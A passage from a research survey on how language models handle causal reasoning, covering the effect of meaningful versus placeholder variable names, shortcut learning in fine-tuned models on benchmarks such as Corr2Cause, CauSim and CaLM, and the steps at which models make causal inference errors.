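|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| LLaMA-2 | 51% | 34% | 44% |
| LLaMA-3 | 62% | 61% | 60% |

GPT-4-turbo did 13 to 15 points better with letters than with real words. GPT-4o also did better with letters, but by a smaller margin. Only GPT-4 gained noticeably from real words. When the premises contain everything a model needs, familiar names add little and can lead it to rely on its beliefs about the world instead.

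The first version of the study, from April 2024, tested this conflict more directly. The premises of its two-variable anti-commonsense questions reversed a known fact, for example by stating that temperature causes altitude and that this is the only causal relation. GPT-4-turbo scored 57% when the intervention was on the supposed effect, compared with 90% when the premises agreed with the facts. Memory may have interfered, since the premises imply that altitude does not cause temperature, while the model's training data supports the opposite.

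GPT-4 had trouble with a longer chain, in which altitude causes age and age causes temperature. Intervening on age breaks the only path from altitude to temperature, so altitude no longer affects temperature. GPT-4 got 73% of such questions right, compared with 100% when both links were true. Each figure is based on fifteen choices of names, so the difference is four answers.

The two versions of the study reach different conclusions. The first says that performance "drops significantly" when questions contain facts the models may have learned. The revision says that the GPT models show no evidence of relying purely on memorised relations. Both report that GPT-4 scored 73% on questions built in the same way, but the revision compares this with GPT-4's 80% on random letters, rather than the 100% it scored on true facts, and finds no significant loss.

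The revision also leaves out the two-variable questions with reversed facts, on which GPT-4-turbo had done badly, so its milder conclusion doesn't overturn the earlier result. Familiar names usually did little harm to GPT-4's performance, but a premise that contradicted a well-known fact could make GPT-4-turbo's much worse. Neither version tested a reasoning model.

### Suggestive labels on the same data

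A model can also follow a label over evidence that it has trouble reading. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce CausalPitfalls, a benchmark on common mistakes in causal analysis, in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. As an illustration, they created data on a drink and the health of people who drink it, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. They made the drink beneficial in one case and harmful in another, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The name had no influence on health in the data.

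| Name | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini gave the answer the name suggested in all four cases. Claude called the drink beneficial every time, regardless of the name or the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases, so accuracy alone would not show that Claude failed differently from the other two.

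Four cases about one invented drink illustrate how labels can mislead models, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The task also requires more than causal reasoning, because the benchmark's datasets have over 500 rows and, in its direct prompts, a model must work from the raw table without running any code. When Du and colleagues let models analyse the data with code, GPT-4.1's score on questions about confounding and selection bias rose from 17% to 47%. A model that can't work out the effect from the table has little to go on except the name. It should say that it can't tell, but if it relies on the name instead, that doesn't show that it would ignore a result it could calculate.

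### Names in causal discovery

In causal discovery, the task of finding a causal graph from data, meaningful names supply information that the data often lack. Anyone who knows that one variable is smoking and another is lung cancer can tell which way the arrow between them points, even if the independences in the data fit either direction.

Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, use this knowledge in their method, MosaCD. A statistical program first tests the data for independences and finds the skeleton. For each link, a language model receives the two variables' names, their descriptions and the relevant independences, and chooses a direction. MosaCD repeats the question several times with the options in both orders. It keeps a choice only if the majority answer is the same in both orders and fits the recorded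 independences. The accepted arrows then help to orient the remaining links.

Lyu and colleagues tested how much the variable names matter by replacing them with the names of animals, colours or atoms. MosaCD's F1 fell from 93% to 67% on Asia, the lung disease network that gpt-5-nano could recite almost perfectly, and from 72% to 36% on Hepar2, a larger medical network.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, as the Asia network shows. The independences determine the direction of five of its eight arrows, but not the direction of the links between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis, smoking and lung cancer, and smoking and bronchitis. A perfect reasoner who didn't know what the variables stood for could only choose at random among the six graphs in the equivalence class. On average, it would get 6.8 of the eight arrows right, for an F1 of about 85%.

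MosaCD's 67% is well below that. Errors in the independence tests, which familiar names can help correct, may explain part of the difference. The language model may also have still chosen directions for meaningless pairs of animals or colours, where a model that reasoned formally would have declined to choose. MosaCD may then have spread some of these arbitrary choices to other links.

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, renamed variables to hide which network they came from while keeping their meaning. In the Asia network, for example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". They asked three inexpensive models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to propose arrows for 26 networks with 8 to 70 variables, and compared the results with those of three statistical algorithms.

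| Source | True links found | Found links with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 60% | 96% |
| Statistical algorithms | 80% | 77% |

The algorithms were better at finding links, and the language models were better at determining their direction, as one would expect if the models were using knowledge about the variables. Combining the two gave a higher F1 than the better one alone in 22 of the 26 networks.

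The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Only 7% of the false arrows were true arrows reversed, but 31% ran from a cause to an effect that it influences only through other variables. Someone who knows that smoking leads to breathlessness may draw an arrow from one to the other, even though in the network smoking causes breathlessness only through lung disease. Telling direct causes from indirect ones requires either more detailed knowledge than this or a check of which variables become independent given others.

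The 96% may be somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new names and descriptions after seeing the true network and the original paper, so it could have included hints about the arrows. Kitson and Constantinou found in an audit that some names still made famous networks recognizable or revealed causal information. The result is best read as showing how well models do with informative descriptions, rather than how well they can work out the arrows themselves.

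Names play a similar role in prediction. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) had language models predict numbers from a few examples. Correct variable names improved the fit (R²) by 0.343 compared with anonymous ones, and the benefit came from the match between names and values, not from the words being meaningful. With five examples, telling the models to consider causal relations between the variables added less than 0.001 to R². The models evidently used the names as background information without being told to.

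### When do names matter?

How much meaningful names help, and even whether they help or hurt, depends first on whether the premises are enough to determine the answer. When they aren't, as in CRASS, e-CARE and much of causal discovery, removing the names lowers accuracy a great deal, and it would lower even a perfect reasoner's accuracy somewhat. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can apply causal rules.

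If the premises are enough to answer the question, the effect of meaningful names probably depends most on whether the model can reason before it answers. Without meaningful names, open-weight models that answered directly lost about seven points on CLadder's intervention questions, through some mixture of lost recall, confusion and damaged text. With reasoning, the gap was 3.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, and neither is clearly different from zero.

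The type of model also matters, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. Caliper's large models had nearly the same average gap as its small ones. GPT-4 did as well with nonsense names as with familiar ones in 2023, while GPT-4-turbo did better on intervention effects when the names were letters. Because stronger models are also more likely to be reasoning models, these studies can't fully separate the effect of model strength from that of reasoning. Separating them would require testing one current model with reasoning on and off, using pairs of grammatical questions that differ only in their names. Half of the pairs should have answers that contradict common sense.

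## Does training on causal problems teach general rules?

Researchers test whether a model trained on causal problems has learned a rule or only surface patterns by changing the variable names, the wording, or the size and shape of the graph, none of which affects the rule. Someone who has learned d-separation can still apply it after any of these changes. Trained models often handle one kind of change but fail on another, and they tend to do best on the kinds of variation included in their training.

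### Fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause

In 2023, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned seventeen models on Corr2Cause, which has more than 200,000 training questions. They tested the models on held-out questions and on two altered versions of those questions. In one, they reworded the causal claim, for example from "A directly causes B" to "A directly affects B". In the other, they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The table gives the F1 scores of five of the models. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of about 26%.

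| Fine-tuned model | Original questions | New wording | New letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7% | 55.5% | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-2 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 31.7% |

The models must have tied their answers to particular letters or to their order. The drop in the last column does not come from losing meaningful names, because neither set of letters means anything.

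Alphabetical order is a likely explanation. The program that generated Corr2Cause only drew arrows from earlier variables to later ones. If it lettered the variables in the same order, a claim such as "D directly causes B" was never valid, because a valid claim has to be true in every graph of the equivalence class, including the one the program started from. A later paper, *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It reports an F1 of zero for one of the two kinds of direct-cause claim and explains that all claims of this kind have the same answer.

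A model that had learned to reject claims that a later letter of the alphabet causes an earlier one would start rejecting valid claims when the variables were relettered in reverse order. RoBERTa-Large MNLI started rejecting valid claims about indirect causes after this change. Judging by its recall, it accepted 59 of the 61 valid claims with the original letters but only 15 with the new ones.

But alphabetical order can't be the whole explanation, because the model's F1 also fell from 98.7% to 70.4% on claims that two variables have a common cause, whose truth doesn't depend on which letter comes first. The model seems to have relied on the familiar letters as well as their order. Fine-tuning probably created this weakness, since Qwen3.5-27B, which had no such training, lost less than one point under the same reversal.

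The new wording lowered RoBERTa-Large MNLI's score even more. The model ended up almost ten points below the version without MNLI training, although that earlier training, in judging whether one ordinary English sentence follows from another, might have been expected to help with paraphrases. Corr2Cause uses one fixed sentence pattern for each of its six kinds of claim, so a model can learn to recognize the patterns without connecting them to their meaning.

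### Teaching one rule at a time

Vashishtha and colleagues tried to avoid dependence on meaningful variable names by generating training questions with random names. In their method, axiomatic training, a model sees many small examples of a single causal rule. The first rule was transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A typical question would be "k7 causes Rb. Rb causes m. Does k7 cause m?", with the answer "yes".

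Researchers trained a very small model, with 67 million parameters, from scratch, so it had no earlier exposure to text about causation. The training data contained about 175,000 questions on chains of three to six variables. Each variable's name was a random string of one to three letters and digits, so no particular letter could predict the answer.

Training only on forward chains left another shortcut available. A model trained this way correctly answered 93% of questions about forward chains of 14 variables, but only 13% about completely reversed chains of six variables, where guessing would score 50%. It had apparently learned to answer "yes" whenever the first variable in the question appeared earlier in the text than the second. This rule works for forward chains of any length, so success on longer ones was no evidence that the model had learned transitivity.

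Randomly reversing some of the arrows in training removes this shortcut. The next table shows how a model trained on both forward and partly reversed chains did on new kinds of question. One column is for a version that uses a "rotary" encoding to track each symbol's position in the text, and the other is for a version with no explicit position encoding.

| Test of transitivity | Rotary encoding | No encoding |
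|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 78% | 66% |
| Partly reversed chain, 15 variables | 71% | 73% |
| Branched graph, 12 variables | 68% | 64% |
| Names of 8–10 characters, 3 variables | 51% | 100% |
| Names of 8–10 characters, 9 variables | 48% | 69% |

Both versions did better than guessing on graphs more than twice as large as any in training. The rotary version was the better of the two on most of the larger graphs, but it did no better than guessing once the names grew longer, even in a chain of three variables. The model reads names one character at a time, so long names also push the other words further apart. The failure probably has more to do with position in the text than with the names themselves, but it still means the rule the model learned is not yet general.

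### From chains to branched graphs

Vashishtha and colleagues next trained the small model on d-separation, again using chains of three to six variables with some arrows reversed. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares both models with GPT-4, which had no special training and had to answer "yes" or "no". The small model's figures are for the rotary version.

| Test of d-separation | Small model | Fine-tuned Llama | GPT-4 |
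|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 7 variables | 96% | 95% | 57% |
| Chain, 10 variables | 92% | 85% | 50% |
| Chain, 14 variables | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| Branched graph, 5 variables | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| Branched graph, 12 variables | 52% | 67% | 52% |

The shape of the graph mattered more than its size. Both trained models did better on ten-variable chains than on five-variable branched graphs, even though five variables was within their training range.

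The models may do worse on branched graphs because they were trained on chains, which don't demonstrate the whole d-separation rule. Any two variables in a chain have only one path between them, so a model never has to check that several paths are all blocked. A collider in a chain has an arrow coming in from each neighbour and therefore has no descendants, so the training never covered the clause about a collider's descendants. The weaker results therefore don't show that the models are unable to learn d-separation.

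To see whether the training helped with differently worded problems, Vashishtha and colleagues tested the Llama model on CLEAR and Corr2Cause without training it on either. On CLEAR's d-separation questions, its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% for yes-or-no questions and from 33% to 50% for multiple choice, a format absent from its training. This is weak evidence of transfer because, judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 30 questions of each kind, so the gains would be three and five more correct answers.

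On Corr2Cause, training on d-separation raised the F1 only from 18% to 20%, while training on transitivity raised it to 37%. This is surprising because a reasoner needs d-separation to work out the graph from the correlations and can use transitivity only afterwards. Order may again explain this. In a forward chain, the cause comes first in the text, and in Corr2Cause the causes probably have names earlier in the alphabet. A model that tended to treat the earlier variable as the cause would score higher on Corr2Cause without working out any graph. Repeating the test with the alphabet reversed would test this explanation.

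### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to penalise models that answer by matching a question to similar ones from training. It consists of pairs of questions that involve the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second is whether the monsoon season increases both (yes). One question of each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will get the test question wrong.

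The kind of question must not give away the answer either, so half of the pairs use events for which the answers are reversed. For example, typing practice increases typing speed, and the week of the city's budget has no effect on either.

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in three ways. The first used only the answers. The second added a short explanation before each answer, for example that no directed path connects the two events. In the third, they began with the same explanations but gradually stopped training the model to reproduce them, starting with the first words. Each score in the table is based on 1,000 test questions.

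| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| With explanations | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Explanations gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The model probably learned very little from training on answers alone, since its scores hardly changed. Wang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the model was matching on meaning, but consistent matching would have produced scores well below 50%, because the most similar training question always has the opposite answer.

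The gains from explanations are also hard to interpret, because each explanation describes the causal structure of events that appear again in the test. Once the model has learned that umbrella sales and traffic jams have a common cause, it can use that fact to answer the other question in the pair. The gains may therefore come from better reasoning or from memorising the causal graphs.

CausalFlip is a poor test of formal reasoning because its questions don't state a graph, so a model has to know or remember causal facts, such as what monsoons do. Its test set uses the same events and sentence patterns as its training set, and every underlying graph has three variables, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to new names, new wording or larger graphs.

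In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues put the same irrelevant text before every explanation in the training set. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points after training with full explanations, but only 9.2 points when the explanations were gradually removed during training. They conclude that a model trained the second way relies less on surface meaning. A simpler reason for the smaller drop is that this method removes the beginning of each explanation first, where the irrelevant text was, so the model had less practice at reproducing that text.

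### Reinforcement learning from correct answers

The studies so far mostly trained models to reproduce given answers or explanations. In reinforcement learning, a model instead makes its own attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared the two approaches on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

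Each training question gives a causal graph and some probabilities, and the model must answer with a number and a "yes" or "no". The questions cover seven quantities, including average effects, direct and indirect effects, and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The graphs have ten variables, with three kinds of names: real words in plausible relations, real words in random relations, and random four-letter strings.

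The model was first trained on a small number of worked solutions, then trained further in one of five ways. The table shows its accuracy on CaLM, an existing benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy on CaLM |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2% |
| A few worked solutions | 51.0% |
| Then comparing good and bad solutions (DPO) | 52.4% |
| Then judging good and bad solutions separately (KTO) | 57.4% |
| Then 3,500 more worked solutions | 70.2% |
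| Then reinforcement learning (PPO) | 92.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 93.5% |

The last two methods, PPO and GRPO, reward a correct final answer in the required format and don't need worked solutions. To estimate whether an attempt was better than expected, PPO uses a second network, while GRPO compares the attempt with others at the same question.

OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, scored only 55.4% on CaLM. But Chen and colleagues used CaLM's method to generate their training questions, so their model was trained on the same types of question, with the same kinds of names and similar wording. It had also learned the benchmark's conventions, which are not always the natural ones.

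In their printed example, a variable called "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion, and nothing confounds the two variables. The question is whether appearance would have been more likely to be high in the low-congestion cases if congestion had been high. The natural answer is "no", since the chance would have fallen by 38.47 percentage points. The answer key gives "yes", with a value of +0.3847, because its formula subtracts the probability in the imagined case from the probability in the actual one.

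A model that reasoned correctly would fail this question unless it knew the convention. No untrained model, including o3, scored above 32% on questions of this type, which ask about effects on the treated. The few worked solutions at the start of training also raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on probabilities of necessity from 1.4% to 78.8%. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that the model mostly learned which formula and format the test required.

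The better evidence of general learning comes from a version of the test reworded by another model. The two models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 85.7% on it, about seven points below their average on the original wording. RoBERTa-Large MNLI had lost 39 points of F1 when Jin and colleagues reworded their claims. The measures differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the newer models depended much less on exact phrasing. This might be because they started from a far more capable language model or because they could write out their reasoning.

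Two other versions of the test make shortcuts harder. One omits the instruction that identifies the quantity to calculate, and the other keeps only questions that require adjusting for a confounder. Chen and colleagues conclude that their models internalised the rules of causal inference. However, they did not design a test with larger graphs or with types of causal question missing from training.

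### Training on causal models written as programs

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tested for several more kinds of transfer. Each training problem is a short Python program in which each variable has a function that computes its value from its causes and a background factor. The names are invented strings, and the functions have no real-world meaning. The model has to give the value of every variable after one or more are changed from outside, or in a counterfactual case. The correct answer comes from running the altered program.

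They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on its own successful attempts at these problems. Training began with programs of two variables and moved on to four, six and eight. The tests used new programs with up to ten variables. In the table, the figures for medical models in English are averages over the ten sizes.

| Test | What was new | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense programs | the programs | 14.7% | 39.2% |
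| Medical programs | names and subject | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical models in English | names, subject and wording | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| School mathematics as programs | source and subject | 33.1% | 39.6% |
| Asia network as a program | source and subject | 4.0% | 15.5% |

The model improved on every test, including those with meaningful names or English descriptions instead of code. Training on code helped more with the English medical questions than training on English descriptions of nonsense models, which led to an average of only 19.4%. Training on code first and then on English gave the best result, 34.4%.

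Accuracy also improved on larger graphs but remained low. It rose from 2% to 15.5% on English medical models with ten variables, two more than in any training problem. The low score partly reflects strict scoring, because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a language model that got each variable right 83% of the time would get all ten right about 15.5% of the time.

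Some types of mathematics question had not appeared in training. On these, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 71.0% for inferring background factors from observations, and from 39.3% to 44.8% for predicting outcomes when nothing is changed. Both skills are part of counterfactual reasoning, so these questions were fairly similar to the training questions. On interventions, which the model had been trained on directly, accuracy rose only from 14.1% to 15.8%.

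Counterfactual accuracy on the same mathematics problems rose much more, from 23.1% to 36.4%. But when the observed facts leave several outcomes possible, Astorga and colleagues accept any one of them as correct. A model can therefore score well without learning to recognise when a question has no definite answer, which formal reasoning sometimes requires.

GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on nonsense programs and 60.9% on medical ones. The small trained model came close to GPT-5.5 on the nonsense programs but remained far behind on the medical ones, so much of what it had learned was evidently specific to the kind of program it was trained on. The comparison is weaker evidence about GPT-5.5's limits, because Astorga and colleagues did not equalise the amount of computation the models used.

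They also tested how much the variety of the training programs mattered. For the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote programs that combined causes in many different ways. For comparison, a simple generator produced programs with only one kind of rule, either "or" or "exclusive or" (which gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1). The last table shows accuracy on counterfactual questions from outside sources.

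| Training programs | School mathematics | Asia | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| Only "or" rules | 30.7% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Only "exclusive or" rules | 31.1% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Varied programs from GPT-5 | 33.0% | 23.0% | 18.2% |

The procedure for answering a counterfactual question is the same whatever rule combines the causes. If the models trained on "or" programs had learned a general form of that procedure, they should have improved on the Asia network too. They improved only on school mathematics, while the model trained on varied programs improved on both.

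## At which steps do models go wrong?

The *CauSim* models trained only on "or" programs had evidently learned only part of the procedure for counterfactuals, but a final score doesn't show which part is missing. To find out, researchers score a model's intermediate results, read its written reasoning, or change one feature of the question, such as the order in which a story mentions events.

### Answers that ignore the question

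A model can fail before it takes any reasoning step by giving the same answer to every question. Qwen2.5-7B did this on CLadder's intervention questions with nonsense names, and Mistral-7B nearly did. Yu and Zhou conclude that such models need familiar names to vary their answers to causal questions at all. But familiar words were not enough for Qwen2.5-7B, which also chose one option throughout CRASS and e-CARE, the two tests about everyday events. Its accuracy there was the same with the original words as with placeholders (32.9% on CRASS and 50.0% on e-CARE).

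Constant answers seem to come mainly from small models that answer directly. All nine large models in the same study varied their answers. GPT-4o mini, which gave constant answers on most of CounterBench, scored 79.9% when Chen and colleagues led it through the stages of their CoIn prompt. Newer reasoning models might also give constant answers, since this is one possible explanation for GPT-5.5's chance-level score on CounterBench.

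### Reading the premises

In a Corr2Cause question, one statement that two variables are independent is enough to remove the link between them, however many variables it lists after "given". Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar examined about 100 questions in which Llama 3.3 70B got at least one link wrong. The pairs it misjudged had 2.86 independence statements on average, compared with 4.13 for the pairs it judged correctly. The statements about misjudged pairs also tended to list more variables after "given". Llama often seemed to need several statements before it removed a link.

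DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of the same Llama model trained to reason at length, made no errors on these questions. It rechecked the links one at a time, with remarks such as "Wait" and "Hold on", in an average of 66 small steps. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar consider this rechecking a key reason for its success. That is plausible, but the model would probably recheck difficult links more often whether or not rechecking helped. It did make errors on the full test, where its F1 for the skeleton was 0.83.

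When the premises come as a story, the order in which events are told can mislead a model. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, used language models to turn chains of events into about 2,500 short stories. Some stories went from cause to effect and others in reverse order. In one of the reversed stories, a charity fundraiser succeeded because a wine tasting had attracted generous patrons, and the tasting took place because an art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated audience. The exhibition is the first cause, but the story mentions it last.

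GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories. In the backward ones, it often mistook the event mentioned first for the cause, and it did worse as the stories grew longer. Neither worked examples nor a request to think step by step helped much. Researchers who had not seen the graphs recovered the right order in 98 of 100 sampled stories, so the stories were clear enough. The small model that Vashishtha and colleagues trained on forward chains learned a similar shortcut, treating whatever came first in the text as the cause.

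Yamin and colleagues also tested stories that contain an unexpected causal link, for example from streambank erosion to higher prices. They took the causal chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims found on the web. The last column of the table shows results when the model wrote out the whole graph and the researchers read the answer from it.

| Story | Causal link | Plain question | Chain of thought | Graph only |
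|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | expected | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | unexpected | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Made from real sentences | expected | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Made from real sentences | unexpected | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The model could usually recover the right graph, but it did not use that graph when it directly answered a question about two events. Similarly, reading the answers from GPT-4o's graph worked as well for backward stories as for forward ones, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4o received both its graph and the story and had to answer the question itself.

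The graph task may also be easier because the answer must be a chain containing all the events. This rules out the answer that erosion has no effect on prices, so a model only has to put the two in order.

The CausalDS results showed that current models rarely misread the graph in a story. But only a test with reversed stories could show whether the order in which a story presents events still misleads them.

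### Finding and orienting the arrows

When Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar split Corr2Cause into four prompts, they also scored the result of each stage. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Stage | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| V-structures | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Meek's rules | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Hypothesis | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

(The 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1-70B conflicts with the overall F1 of 65.3% that the same study reports for it.)

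The two stronger models almost never made a mistake in the skeleton or the v-structures. They lost accuracy later, when they had to orient the remaining links and judge the hypothesis. The size of the last drop is hard to interpret because the early scores are based on links and arrows, while the last is based on verdicts, only about 15% of which should be "yes". Errors also carry over from each stage to the next, and a single wrong arrow can reverse a verdict.

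o3-mini's precision and recall show what kind of mistake it made at the end. They imply that it missed about 40 of the 180 valid hypotheses and accepted about 14 invalid ones. It was therefore more often too cautious than too credulous.

### Checking every graph in the class

Models can easily be too cautious at this stage and reject a hypothesis that holds. One counterexample is enough to reject a hypothesis, but accepting it requires showing that it holds in every graph of the equivalence class. If all the variables are linked to one another, the class contains 24 graphs for four variables and 720 for six, so a model needs an argument that covers them all at once.

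Even a small class can be deceptive. Suppose B and C are independent given A, A and D are independent given B and C, and there are no other independences. The PC algorithm finds the arrows B → D ← C and leaves the links A–B and A–C without a direction. Three graphs fit:

- B ← A → C, with B → D ← C
- B → A → C, with B → D ← C
- B ← A ← C, with B → D ← C

The hypothesis that A causes D through something else is true in all three graphs, though the route differs. A can't have arrows coming in from both B and C, because that would create a new v-structure. At least one arrow must therefore leave A, and whether it goes to B or C, it leads on to D. But the algorithm's output has no chain of arrows from A to D, so a model that only follows arrows will incorrectly answer "no".

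Missing cases like this would produce the kind of caution o3-mini showed, though it may not explain all of o3-mini's errors. Models from 2026 still seem to have this difficulty, since a Qwen model given a single prompt missed most of the valid hypotheses about seven-variable graphs.

### Colliders, for models and people

People have well-known difficulties with colliders, so their errors can be compared with those of models. In the earlier example of two coins, at least one of which shows heads, A is certain to show heads if B shows tails but has only a 50% chance if B shows heads. The difference, 0.5, measures how strongly one cause explains away the other.

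Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question describes two independent causes of one effect, such as two influences on the economy, and asks how likely one of the three variables is. The questions include no probabilities, so no single number is correct. The students explained away only weakly, at about 0.1 on the measure above. They also changed their estimate of one cause after learning about the other when they knew nothing about the effect, which contradicts the causes' independence.

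Most models explained away much more strongly than people and treated the causes as independent, although a minority treated them as linked, as people do. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) likewise found that 24 of 30 models explained away more than people did. Older models had more trouble. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-4o explained away most strongly of the four models tested, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not explain away at all.

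Weak explaining away isn't necessarily an error. Suppose each cause is present half the time and produces the effect in 80% of cases. With no other causes, the measure of explaining away is 0.45. If unmentioned causes also produce the effect half the time, it falls to 0.12, close to the students' value. The questions did not rule out such causes, so the students may have allowed for them. A formal question permits only the stated causes, so the models' stricter reading is correct there.

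Irrelevant text can disturb this reasoning. When Dettki and colleagues added unrelated sentences, many models explained away less, and more of them treated the causes as linked. Chain of thought largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers in all eight versions of the task, including those with both irrelevant text and random strings as names.

A model can estimate these probabilities sensibly and still draw the wrong causal conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on CLadder's collider-bias questions even with reasoning on, which shows that 2026 reasoning models still have some trouble with colliders.

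### Answering a different question

Suppose golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they are also more experienced and train harder. Someone who concludes from the difference in scores that changing to that brand would improve a player's score has answered a question about intervention with a correlation. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, call this rung collapse, after the rungs of Pearl's ladder, and define it as answering a question at one level with reasoning from a lower level.

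They measured it on 1,360 cases from *CausalT5k* in which a correlation makes a false causal claim tempting. They then tried two kinds of feedback on the cases each model had got wrong. One kind addressed only the answer, and the other criticised the causal reasoning, for instance by pointing out a confounder the model had not considered.

| Model | Accepted the false claim | Corrected after feedback on the answer | Corrected after causal criticism |
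|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |

Chang and Geng describe GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 as stubborn because they rarely changed their answers until they received a causal reason. This may not be a fault, since in a yes-or-no test a model that switches its answer whenever somebody objects will correct every mistake without reasoning. The success of causal criticism is also hard to interpret, because pointing out a confounder suggests the answer "no", which was correct in all 1,360 cases. Chang and Geng report further tests in which the critic did not know the correct answer, and conclude that the causal content was what helped.

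The low rates in the first column have a similar weakness, since a model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score. *CausalT5k* reports that, on 100 cases that included valid claims, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 60% of the valid claims and GPT-5.2 accepted 90%, and both rejected every invalid one.

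The rates also depend on the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 15.1% of the false claims in the main experiment but 3.8% in a later run with new prompts, about the same as GPT-5.2's rate. Simple cases of rung collapse therefore seem uncommon in recent models. The models tested on CausalDS still showed a subtler form, often claiming that observational data could determine an effect when the graph did not support this.

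### Carrying the inference through

A model can identify the right causal graph and the right question and still reason incorrectly from them. Chen and colleagues classified the errors in a sample of 50 answers to CounterBench questions, generated with the CausalCoT prompt. In 86% of the errors, the model extracted the causal relations correctly but made a mistake in working out whether the outcome would occur. In another 12%, it misread the relations. In the remaining 2%, it worked out the outcome correctly but stated the opposite.

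One of the published failures shows how such an error happens. In the example, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog occurs when Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would still occur if neither Nuv nor Splee occurred.

Without Nuv, there is no Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, and then Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow in turn, so the answer is "yes". The model instead wrote the relation as "Druk → Plog". It reasoned that no Druk meant no Plog, carried this mistake down the chain and answered "no".

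The arrow is correct in a causal graph, because Druk does affect Plog. But an arrow doesn't show whether a cause promotes or prevents its effect, or whether two causes are both needed. The 86% may therefore include cases in which the model had lost part of the premises before it began inferring.

CoIn addresses this weakness by asking the model to write down the "and", "or" and "not" in each relation. With CoIn, the total number of errors fell. The share from inference fell to 46%, while the share from misread relations rose to 50%. If GPT-4o's errors were split in the same proportions, its inference errors would have fallen from about 21% of all questions to 5%, and its errors from misread relations would have risen from about 3% to 5%.

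Reasoning models lose track less often, as GPT-5.5's large gain from reasoning on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals suggests.

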